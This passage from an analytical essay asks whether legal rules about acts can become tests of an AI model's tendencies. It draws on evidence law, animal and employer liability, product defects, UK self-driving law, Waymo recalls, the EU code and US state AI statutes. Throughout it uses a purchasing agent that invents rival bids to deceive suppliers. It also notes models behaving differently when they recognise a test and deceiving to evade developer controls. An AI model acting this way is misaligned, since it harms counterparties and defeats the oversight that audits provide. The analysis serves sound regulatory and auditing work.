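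This distinction is easy to exploit, because a jury that hears about an earlier lie for one purpose will probably also use it for the other. *Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, reports that many US federal appeals courts liberally admit evidence of earlier bad acts in criminal trials. Since 2020, prosecutors have had to give written notice of a purpose other than propensity and explain how the evidence serves it.

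The notes quote California's law reform commission, which rejected wider use of character evidence in civil cases because it is "of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial". The commission also feared that it would distract jurors from what happened and let them reward good people and punish bad ones. In 1948, the Supreme Court accepted that character evidence has some value but worried about confusion, unfair surprise and prejudice. On either view, jurors are likely to give the evidence more weight than they should.

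A habit, however, can count as evidence of what someone did on a particular occasion. The notes define character as a general disposition, such as honesty or carefulness, and a habit as a regular response to a specific recurring situation, such as signalling before a left turn or taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. A court has to consider "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response", but according to the notes, nobody can state precisely how much of either is enough. One court rejected evidence that a man accused of theft regularly observed the Sabbath, on the grounds that religious practice is too voluntary to be invariable. Another court accepted evidence that a man killed in a plane crash had flown planes from the same factory on four other occasions, to help establish whether he had been the pilot or a passenger.

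Many audit results resemble evidence of character more than evidence of habit. A deception score averaged over hundreds of unrelated scenarios, for example, describes a general trait. If the purchasing agent invents a rival bid in 95 of 100 runs in which a supplier has just refused a discount, its behavior is much closer to a habit. The auditor also has a larger sample than most witnesses could offer about a person. An agent that invents bids in 14 of every 1,000 negotiations may be dangerously dishonest, but it does this too rarely to have a habit of lying in the legal sense.

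### Do the reasons apply to a model?

Lawyers give several reasons for refusing to judge people by their dispositions, and they don't all apply equally well to software.

Freedom matters because a person disposed to cheat may still decide not to, and if the state punished him first, it would take that decision away. It is uncertain whether a model decides anything in this sense, but an audit takes less away from it either way. An auditor can put the model in the same situation 100 times, and if it stays honest in 60 of those runs, they count in its favour. Marshall's version of the act requirement doesn't depend on freedom, but it is no easier to apply. It requires behaviour that society has an interest in preventing. The model does produce a false email in the audit, but society has little interest in preventing a lie to an imaginary supplier, except for what it suggests about how the model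 would treat real suppliers.

In *Robinson*, the Court was concerned that jailing people for addiction would be unfair because they may be blameless. A model does not choose its training either, but retraining or withdrawing it is not obviously a punishment, and a developer can do so without blaming the model. Unless there is evidence that models have interests that such treatment could damage, unfairness to the model is a weak reason not to judge it by its propensities.

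The worry about prejudice applies mainly in court. A jury that reads a transcript in which a model schemes against its users may want to punish the developer, regardless of what caused the accident. An auditor doesn't have to decide what caused an accident, because the audit is about the model's tendencies. Auditors can still give too much weight to a vivid transcript, but unlike a court considering a defendant's past, they can run the scenario again.

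Poor prediction, the reason for distrusting character evidence that auditors most need to address, is a problem for models too. People who are honest with their friends may cheat on their taxes, and models can be just as inconsistent. GPT-5, for example, was inconsistent about reporting wrongdoing when its instructions changed. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing more situations and reporting the results for each separately. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, and running more tests won't correct for that.

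### The people who depend on the model

Fairness and freedom may still matter even though a model is not a person, because a ban affects the people who use and sell it. If a regulator bans the purchasing agent, the café chain loses a system it may have spent months building its ordering around, and the developer loses the income. If the chain was willing to read every email before it went out, the ban would rest on what a less careful customer might have allowed, and the chain could fairly complain that nobody had given it the chance to act well.

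This objection is serious against a careless audit but weaker against judging models before they cause harm. Losing the use of a product is much less severe than going to jail. In *Robinson*, the Court accepted that a state may quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and a quarantine restricts them far more than a product ban restricts a café. The developer and its customers still have a claim to fair treatment, which would reasonably include advance notice of the standard and a chance to challenge the test. They also need to know what would end the ban, because a regulator that kept a model off the market until it was "safe", without defining the term, would repeat the fault that Marshall found in committing people until they were cured.

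When a developer withdraws its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, much of this objection no longer applies. Customers may be disappointed, but they usually have no right to a product that the developer hasn't released.

### Dangerous animals

Courts have long judged dispositions in cases about animals. Under the old English common law, the keeper of a wild animal had to pay for the harm it did, while the keeper of a tame one had to pay if he knew it was vicious. The usual proof was an earlier attack, which is why people say every dog is allowed one free bite. But a keeper who had seen his dog lunge at visitors might be liable even for its first bite.

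The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales. Section 2(1) makes keepers strictly liable for damage by an animal of a dangerous species. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* quotes the definition, which covers species that are not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. If a lion escapes from a zoo and injures a visitor, the court doesn't have to consider whether that lion was gentle. Exchange Chambers also mentions *Behrens*, an earlier case that lawyers often cite as an influence on the Act. In that case, a trained circus elephant took fright at a small dog and people were hurt. The judge thought the elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law treated all elephants as dangerous.

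Section 2(2) requires a claimant to satisfy three conditions for other species. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it occurred. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about the characteristic. Judges have complained about the drafting for decades. Deka Chambers (2021) quotes one who called it "oracular and opaque" and another who called it "grotesque".

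The section's words about particular circumstances are its most useful part for thinking about models. A dog that is placid except when it has puppies to guard can satisfy the condition. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses panicked, broke out of their field and collided with a car. Horses rarely bolt onto a main road, but frightened ones may, and the House of Lords held the keepers liable although the trial judge had not found them careless. An agent that is honest except when the café will close unless cup prices fall has the same kind of conditional disposition. A court applying this approach would need to know that the dangerous circumstances were present and that the responsible person knew how the agent behaved in them, but not how the agent behaves on average across all situations.

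The keeper has to pay for the damage. Smith explains in *Liability under the Animals Act 1971* that the keeper is normally the owner or whoever has possession of the animal. The section applies only where an animal has caused damage, so the claimant needs an actual injury or loss. An Oxford University Press textbook chapter notes that a handler who deliberately sets a dog on someone can be liable for battery. Similarly, when a café owner tells the AI agent to invent a quote, the agent's own tendencies hardly matter.

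The comparison with animals fails in several ways. A court can rely on centuries of experience with horses, but a new AI model may have been in use for only a few weeks, and its successor may behave differently. Possession is also hard to assign when the model runs on the developer's computers under another business's instructions. Treating all advanced models as a dangerous species would avoid these difficulties, but it would ignore the differences that audits measure, so a developer would gain nothing legally from making its model more docile.

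### An employee with a propensity for fraud

The cup case involves fraud, which animals can't commit, so the law on employees is a closer comparison. An employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone whom a reasonable check would have shown to be dangerous, or for negligently supervising or keeping an employee after signs of danger appear. Unlike vicarious liability, these claims depend on the employer's own carelessness.

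For the proposed duty of AI developers, Ramakrishnan draws on the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023). According to the complaint, Andrew Caspersen, an employee of the investment bank PJT, sent a client a fake invoice and kept an $8.1 million fee that belonged to the bank. He lost the money trading securities. When colleagues asked about the missing fee, he said the client wouldn't pay until a nonexistent further stage of the deal had closed. A month later he used his work email and the bank's documents to persuade a charitable foundation to put $25 million into a fictitious investment. He used part of that money to pay the bank its missing fee. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a four-year prison sentence.

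The foundation sued PJT for negligent supervision. The court said that a claimant must show that the employer knew, or had reason to know, of the employee's propensity for the sort of behaviour that caused the harm. The employer must also have known, or had reason to know, that it could control the employee and needed to. The employee must have committed the wrong on the employer's premises or with resources that came with the job. Finally, the poor supervision must have caused the loss.

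The decision also addresses which past conduct should warn an employer. Caspersen allegedly had 10 to 15 alcoholic drinks a day and checked his personal investments every few minutes. The court held that these habits wouldn't have warned the bank of fraud, because earlier conduct has to be similar to the act that causes the injury, and neither habit is dishonest. The lie about the missing fee was similar enough. PJT argued that an employer should be liable only if it actually knew of several earlier acts of the same kind. The court disagreed because an employer could then avoid liability by not looking into its employees' conduct.

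This test would be sensible for a café chain with an AI purchasing agent. If the agent often miscounted boxes, the chain would have no particular reason to expect fraud, but it would have reason to check the agent's other emails if the agent had falsely told one supplier that a late payment was already in the post. A published audit showing that the model invents quotes under pressure might also give the chain notice, even if nobody there had read it. The wholesaler would also have a good answer to the objection that it had no special relationship with the chain, because it dealt with the chain through the chain's own email account, much as the foundation dealt with PJT.

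The case supports the view that a rule about acts can describe a disposition. The judges discussed a "propensity to commit fraud" without needing a separate theory of dishonest character. They identified the propensity by the wrong involved, fraud, and looked for earlier behaviour of the same sort. But they didn't rule on Caspersen's disposition itself. It mattered because PJT may have been careless in ignoring it, and PJT would have owed the foundation nothing if he had never defrauded anyone. The court also let the claim proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

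Proof of the disposition can be fairly weak, because the court is deciding what a careful employer would have noticed. One suspicious answer may be enough to require an investigation, though it would be a poor basis for estimating how often someone lies. Rule 404 does not bar such evidence when a person's character is itself part of the claim. One example in the notes is a claim for negligently lending a car to an incompetent driver. Rule 405 allows proof by specific incidents in such cases.

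Judge Madeline Singas, dissenting, thought that the decision exposed banks and law firms to limitless liability for financial losses, since any employee with a telephone can defraud a stranger. The majority answered that an employer can be liable only if it had notice of the employee's particular propensity and failed to act reasonably. The dissent's worry is greater with AI models, because a developer may have a million copies of a dishonest agent at work at once, compared with PJT's one dishonest employee, Caspersen, and a single published audit could put thousands of businesses on notice on the same day.

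Models also differ from employees in that they can't currently commit torts. Employers can assume a good deal about an ordinary adult, including some fear of dismissal or prison. Nobody knows how much of this a business can assume about a model, and a model's good record in one job may be weak evidence of how it will behave in the next. The developer also made the agent, whereas PJT only hired Caspersen.

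### A defective design

Product liability better fits the fact that all copies of a model share the same weights. A claimant who alleges a design defect argues that the whole product line is too dangerous, rather than that one unit was badly made. A finding about a model's design therefore applies to every copy, just as a finding about the design of a lawnmower's blade guard applies to every mower of that type.

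US courts use two main tests for defective design, and *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California case about a high-lift loader, combined them. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and whether it would have made the product worse. In many states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

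The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula applied to the design as a whole. In the earlier example, a model that invents a bid in one of every 1,000 negotiations causes about $10 million of losses a year among a developer's 10,000 customers. Suppose a redesigned model does so in one of every 5,000, which prevents $8 million of those losses, but costs $5 more per negotiation to run. The customers hold a million negotiations a year, so the redesign costs $5 million and the original looks defective. If the redesign instead cost $10 more per negotiation, or $10 million in all, the original would pass the test with the same propensity to lie.

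A design can therefore be legally acceptable because nobody has found an affordable improvement. An auditor might still call the model unfit to negotiate, since the wholesaler is no better off if every other model lies as much. The test also requires an estimate of how people use the product. Manufacturers can list most foreseeable uses of a lawnmower, including some misuses, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for any list to be close to complete. A change that makes the model safer for teenagers in distress may also make it less useful to a novelist or a nurse.

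The consumer-expectation test avoids some of this arithmetic, but California's highest court has limited it to cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the product's safety. The test would probably help when a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself, because ordinary people can say with confidence that it should not. They have no settled expectation about how persistently an agent should pursue a discount, so the test probably would not help there.

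Claimants can prove a design defect with expert evidence, test results, records of similar accidents and comparisons with other designs. Audits could supply much of this. The manufacturer, and often the seller, is liable for the defect, but only after the product has injured someone. A driver whose brakes could have failed but did not has no claim for personal injury, although the danger may justify a recall. Product liability also seldom covers purely financial loss, so the wholesaler would probably recover nothing even if it proved the agent was badly designed.

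In the United States, it is unclear whether a model is a product, though the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. That distinction will be hard to apply when the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain things. Ramakrishnan lists other activities that product liability covers badly, including a developer's internal use of its own model and the release of open-source models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so it would be difficult to treat them as a product that OpenAI had sold. Ramakrishnan also objects to the law's special focus on consumers' interests. In the cup case, the consumer is the café chain, which got cheaper cups, and the victim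 is someone else.

### Which comparison works best

Design defect law is the best match for a general-purpose model, because it covers things that a company made and copied, and failure rates are an ordinary part of proving a defect. Its main weakness is that it has few rules for conduct such as lying. Negligent supervision law handles such conduct better, because a court can use the rule against fraud to decide which earlier behaviour was a warning. Animal law is the weakest match overall, but it treats dispositions that appear only in particular circumstances more precisely than the other two areas do.

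In all three areas, a court awards damages only after someone has suffered a loss. English law allows magistrates to act earlier against dangerous dogs, though not by awarding damages. Under the Dogs Act 1871, they can order the owner to keep the dog under proper control, or order the dog destroyed, even if it has injured no one and the owner has committed no offence. The magistrates judge the dog's disposition, and the order binds its owner. They don't have to adapt a rule about acts, because "dangerous" already describes a disposition.

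## Laws that judge a machine's behaviour before anyone is harmed

Most of the rules that people want AI models to follow forbid acts, such as lying or stealing, and contain no word like "dangerous". Britain's law on self-driving vehicles is the clearest case of a legislature turning rules about acts into a test of a machine's disposition.

### An acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it passes the self-driving test, which requires it to be capable of travelling "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring the road. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Officials therefore have to judge how likely the vehicle is to break traffic rules, whether or not it has ever broken one.

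A car can't commit an offence, so the Act defines infractions for vehicles. A vehicle commits one if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, with a person in control. When officials apply this test, they must assume that nothing can be proved about the imagined driver's mental state. Speeding therefore counts, because it is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, but an offence that requires proof of the driver's intent does not.

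This assumption removes the mental element, which has caused much difficulty in lawsuits over AI models. It works for traffic offences because most of them don't depend on what the driver knew or wanted, but it would not work for fraud, which does. If Parliament passed a similar Act for purchasing agents and kept the assumption, inventing a rival bid would not be an infraction, because nobody could prove that the imagined buyer knew the bid was false.

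The traffic offences themselves contain no standard like "acceptably low risk". A driver who runs one red light in ten years has still committed an offence. Parliament had to add a tolerable rate, and it left the Secretary of State to decide what is tolerable. It also made the result of the test depend on driving conditions. A car may pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre, so each authorisation has to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes.

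### The careful and competent driver

For safety, as opposed to legality, the Act requires the government to write a statement of principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make Britain's roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in its public consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft proposes ten principles, the first of which is that vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, so the proposed safety standard also covers legality.

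The department points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Others said a higher standard would delay vehicles that might save lives. Industry respondents said nobody had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure it.

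The department also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against one, partly for statistical reasons. Roughly five people die on British roads for every billion miles travelled. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles do no worse, which is far more than small pilot schemes will cover. Less serious collisions are more common and would need fewer miles, but police records of them are less reliable in some areas. Officials would also learn the collision rate only after they had allowed the vehicles onto the roads.

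The draft relies on behaviour that examiners can observe, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to bad weather. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for human learners. The department believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers.

That inference is the weakest part of the approach. An examiner can pass a human learner after a short drive because people who can handle a roundabout and a parked lorry can usually handle most other situations. Nobody yet knows how far this holds for software. A vehicle might drive well for months and then misread a situation that no human would find difficult. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the government to monitor authorised vehicles and report on them every year.

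### Who answers for an infraction

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be of good repute and financially sound. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the company will usually supply much of the information regulators rely on, and the Act creates specific crimes for misrepresenting or withholding information that matters to safety. If the vehicle can make a journey with no responsible person on board, a licensed operator must also oversee it.

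A person at the controls of a vehicle that is driving itself does not commit an offence through the way it drives. They must still make sure that the vehicle is insured and that children wear seat belts, and they must take over when the vehicle issues a valid request to do so.

Once a vehicle is on the road, regulators no longer need to estimate a risk before they act. After a single infraction, the Secretary of State can suspend the authorisation, fine the company, or issue a compliance notice ordering it to make similar infractions less likely across all the authorised vehicles it is responsible for. If the infraction has caused a road user "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance", the company may have to put it right or pay compensation. These powers do not require proof that the company was careless, but they do not apply if the infraction was wholly the operator's fault.

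The UK Parliament used the same traffic rules in two ways. Whether a vehicle may drive depends on a forecast of its future infractions, while one actual infraction allows the regulator to intervene. An actual infraction is easier to prove than a forecast but, as the earlier calculations about the careful and careless models showed, one infraction is poor evidence of a high rate. A sensible regulator would treat it as a reason to investigate. The Act allows the regulator to suspend a vehicle's authorisation but does not require it to, so a vehicle that strays into a bus lane once need not lose its authorisation.

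### A test that nobody has yet applied

By late 2026 Britain had not authorised any vehicle under the Act, because the Secretary of State may not do so until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The responsible minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would put the final version to a vote in 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

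Another part of the Act, in force since May 2026, already lets companies apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London that September, but under ordinary minicab licences. Those licences require a human in the driver's seat who is legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At that point no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

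The draft principles also do not define "acceptably low" numerically, and industry would like some flexibility in how officials apply them. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an account of its response, the trade association techUK asks officials to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. This is reasonable, since a careful driver may cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. But each breach that officials excuse moves the test further from traffic law as written.

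Evidence from abroad may not settle whether a vehicle is fit for British roads. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly is not convinced that such results will carry over to London's more complicated streets. Here again, the conditions of deployment may differ from those in which the evidence was gathered. Waymo's figures also concern injuries, so they don't establish whether its vehicles obey the law.

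### Recalls for rolling stops

US federal law obliges a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if nobody has been hurt. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that the government could prove such a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, and that "significant" meant only more than trivial. Federal regulators don't approve a car's driving behaviour before it goes on the road, although some states require permits for driverless services.

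In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla had programmed them to roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected nobody moving nearby and the speed limits were low. State laws require drivers to stop completely. Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, that it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but agreed to disable it after meeting with the agency.

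This disposition was unusually easy to identify because Tesla had designed it and could describe exactly when it would occur. Many human drivers also make rolling stops, so regulators might have found nothing wrong with the software if they had compared it with ordinary drivers. NHTSA was concerned that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

### Waymo and the school buses

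In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles after a media report about a Waymo car that drove around such a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the problem as traffic safety violations. In a letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA wrote that it was examining the system's ability to follow the law on school buses.

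One filmed incident was enough for NHTSA to open an inquiry into a tendency. The agency cited a high likelihood of similar incidents, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*. It could reasonably expect more of them because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by that July, as Government Technology reports, and cars driven that far encounter many school buses.

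In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. According to its explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up buses, so a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then illegally drive on to get out of the way. An auditor who tested only whether the cars stopped for buses might have missed this.

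In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo accepted that driving past a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision and stated that no such collision had occurred. Waymo had updated the software by then, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

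None of these accounts describes an injury in the school-bus incidents. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. That collision did not appear to involve a school bus, and NHTSA is investigating it separately.

The rate of violations is harder to establish than the count. The 32 violations should be compared with the number of times the cars encountered a school bus rather than with the 100 million miles they drove, because a car can only pass a bus illegally where there is one. Waymo's safety chief put the number of encounters at thousands a week across the country. If it was 2,000 a week, the cars had about 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks, and 32 violations would be one in every 1,250. The true rate could be lower if there were more encounters, or higher if there were unrecorded violations in other cities.

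One of the Austin incidents shows that a car's behaviour may depend on people as well as software. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. If people were driving them, the Waymo car did no worse than those drivers, but it still broke Texas law, and a careful and competent driver would have waited.

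NHTSA treated the breach of the traffic rule as a sign of danger, but the legal test was still whether the defect created an unreasonable risk of accidents. Waymo's other recalls in 2026 show that a defect can meet this test without any reference to law-breaking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars driving at speed through motorway construction zones. Under the British test, by contrast, driving in a bus lane counts as an infraction when it incurs a penalty charge, even if it puts nobody at risk.

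### "Lawlessness" in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to the British test than any other official text on general-purpose AI, because it lists "lawlessness" as a model propensity. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to set out one way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The list, in Appendix 1.3.2 of the code's safety and security chapter, also includes tendencies to deceive and to collude with other AI models.

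A model is lawless in this sense if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. As in the British Act, a reader has to imagine a person in the machine's place and apply the law to that person. Through the code, a public authority has endorsed in principle the use of human legal duties to describe a model's tendencies, even though the model itself has no duties.

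It is much less clear who the imagined person is. A driver's duties are the same whatever the make of car, but the café chain's purchasing agent might resemble an employee, a self-employed broker or a person who merely passes on messages, and these people can owe different duties to the chain and to the wholesaler. When the same model answers questions about a rash, the similarly situated person might be a doctor or a well-read friend. "Reasonable regard" also requires less than perfect compliance, and the code doesn't define how much less.

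The appendix lists lawlessness as a possible source of systemic risk that developers should consider when they identify such risks, not as a test that a model must pass, so these gaps matter less than they might. Developers must then analyse the risks they identify and decide whether those risks are acceptable, using criteria that they largely set themselves. The code requires this in every case for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that often invents rival bids would have a listed propensity, but its developer could record it, conclude that it doesn't make any large-scale harm much more likely, and release the model.

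Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before August 2025.

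The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, and the Act does not make it an offence to release a lawless model. A developer might face enforcement for a poor risk assessment if it never looked for lawlessness, but probably not if it looked, found a good deal of petty dishonesty and documented it properly. The Commission can withdraw a model because of its disposition before anyone is harmed, but only if the danger is on a far larger scale than in the cup case.

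### Crimes committed by nobody

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count. One is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretences) if a human had committed it.

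Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for developers also depends on how the law would treat a human who did the same thing. But California's SB 53 lacks the rule that makes the British definition workable, a rule about what to assume of the imagined human's mind. Murder and theft depend on what the offender intended. If officials assumed, as in Britain, that nothing could be proved about that person's mind, most of the crimes listed in SB 53 would be excluded. Officials presumably have to infer an intention from the model's behaviour, perhaps including its written reasoning, and a developer could dispute the inference.

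The false email to the wholesaler might well have been theft by false pretences if a human buyer had sent it, but it is far from a catastrophic risk. Even the 500 costly lies a year in the earlier example add up to only $10 million, across 500 separate incidents.

The definition also doesn't forbid anything. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that found a serious risk of autonomous theft, described it honestly and followed its published framework could release the model and still comply with SB 53.

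One part of SB 53 comes closer to judging a disposition. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The rule doesn't apply if the deception happened during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception is sensible for a reporting rule, since audits would otherwise produce too many reports, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that auditors mostly collect.

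The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it, provided the harm reached 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. More importantly, it barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The ban would have given legal force to a judgement about a model's dispositions, though only where the potential harm was extremely large.

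Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's and removed the bar on deployment. The act now mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

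| Law | What rules for humans contribute | Can a bad tendency alone keep the machine out of use? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The definition of an infraction | Yes, once authorisation begins |
| US vehicle recalls | A sign that the driving may be dangerous | Yes, if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The definition of "lawlessness", one possible source of risk | Only if the Commission acts on a serious systemic risk |
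| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Part of the definition of a catastrophic risk | No |

### Could a purchasing agent take a driving test?

Several things that make the Automated Vehicles Act plausible for cars are missing for general-purpose models. This weakens the case for copying the Act and requiring every such model to have an acceptably low risk of breaking the law.

Regulators know how far cars drive, and with some effort they can estimate how often those cars meet a school bus or a red light. An AI developer knows how many requests its model has handled, but not how many of those requests created a situation in which it might misbehave. To estimate how readily the model lies to suppliers, for example, someone has to count the negotiations in which a lie would have been useful. The developer may not be able to do that without reading its customers' correspondence.

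Driving is also a bounded activity. A road authority can more or less write down the long list of things a car can do wrong, and can authorise the car for certain roads only. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may both negotiate and give tax advice, under the laws of dozens of countries. No official could specify every circumstance in which the model may operate, and an authorisation that didn't specify them would be close to meaningless.

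The third difference, which may be the hardest to overcome, is that successful lies are harder to detect than passing a stopped school bus. Austin's school buses carry cameras, and bystanders can see a car drive past a stop arm, but a wholesaler cannot tell a successful lie about a rival's price from a true statement. The regulator would therefore hear mainly about clumsy lies, and a model that became better at lying might appear to have become more honest.

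Still, a business often uses a general-purpose model for a single job. A regulator could authorise a particular agent to buy supplies for shops and cafés under one country's law, on condition that the company running it keeps complete records. The records would provide some of the visibility that cameras provide on the road. They would also show how many negotiations took place and what information the agent had in each. A company would need another authorisation to use the same model to sell insurance.

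The idea of an authorised self-driving entity would carry over even more easily. If a statute named one company in advance to answer for the purchasing agent's infractions, and allowed the regulator to order compensation without proof of carelessness, the wholesaler could recover its money without anyone having to treat the agent as a legal person. Such a statute would make these agents more expensive, and some small developers might stay out of the market rather than answer for lies they could not have prevented.

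The regulator would still need a definition of the infraction. Under the British assumption about mental state, the invented bid would not count as one, so legislators would have to write a new rule that officials could apply to the records, such as a ban on quoting a rival's price that the agent had never received. That rule would cover the invented bid, but it would also cover an honest mix-up between two suppliers, which the law of deceit would not.

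## Turning a rule about acts into a test of a model's tendencies

Someone can use records to check whether an agent broke a legal rule against quoting a rival's price it never received. An auditor can rewrite the law of deceit as a similarly checkable rule without waiting for Parliament, then count how often a model breaks it. To do this, the auditor has to choose a norm, restate its elements as observable conduct, find a substitute for the mental element, build scenarios, judge which runs contain a violation, weight the results and set a limit.

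### Choosing the rule and restating it

The café chain's agent may buy from suppliers in several countries, and the same email may be lawful in one and unlawful in another. Kolt and colleagues list decisions that anyone aligning an AI system with the law has to make, and an auditor faces the same ones. They include whose law applies (that of the place where the system operates, for example, or of its developer or user), which areas of law count and how to interpret them. Under the tort of deceit, a lie is not a wrong until a supplier believes it and loses money. England's Fraud Act 2006 might be easier to test against, because a person can commit fraud by dishonestly making a false statement for gain even if nobody believes it.

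Suppose the auditor chooses deceit anyway. The auditor counts an outgoing message as a false statement of fact if it mentions a rival's offer that doesn't appear in the agent's records. Deceit also requires that the speaker meant the other side to act on the statement. The auditor replaces this requirement with a condition about context, that the message must go to a supplier during a price negotiation. A draft that the agent shows only to the café's owner doesn't count.

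Reliance and loss are harder to restate because they depend on what the supplier does. The auditor can drop them or ask whether the statement would matter to an ordinary supplier deciding on a price. Either way, the test covers more than the tort, since it also counts lies that cause the supplier no loss.

### Substitutes for knowledge and intent

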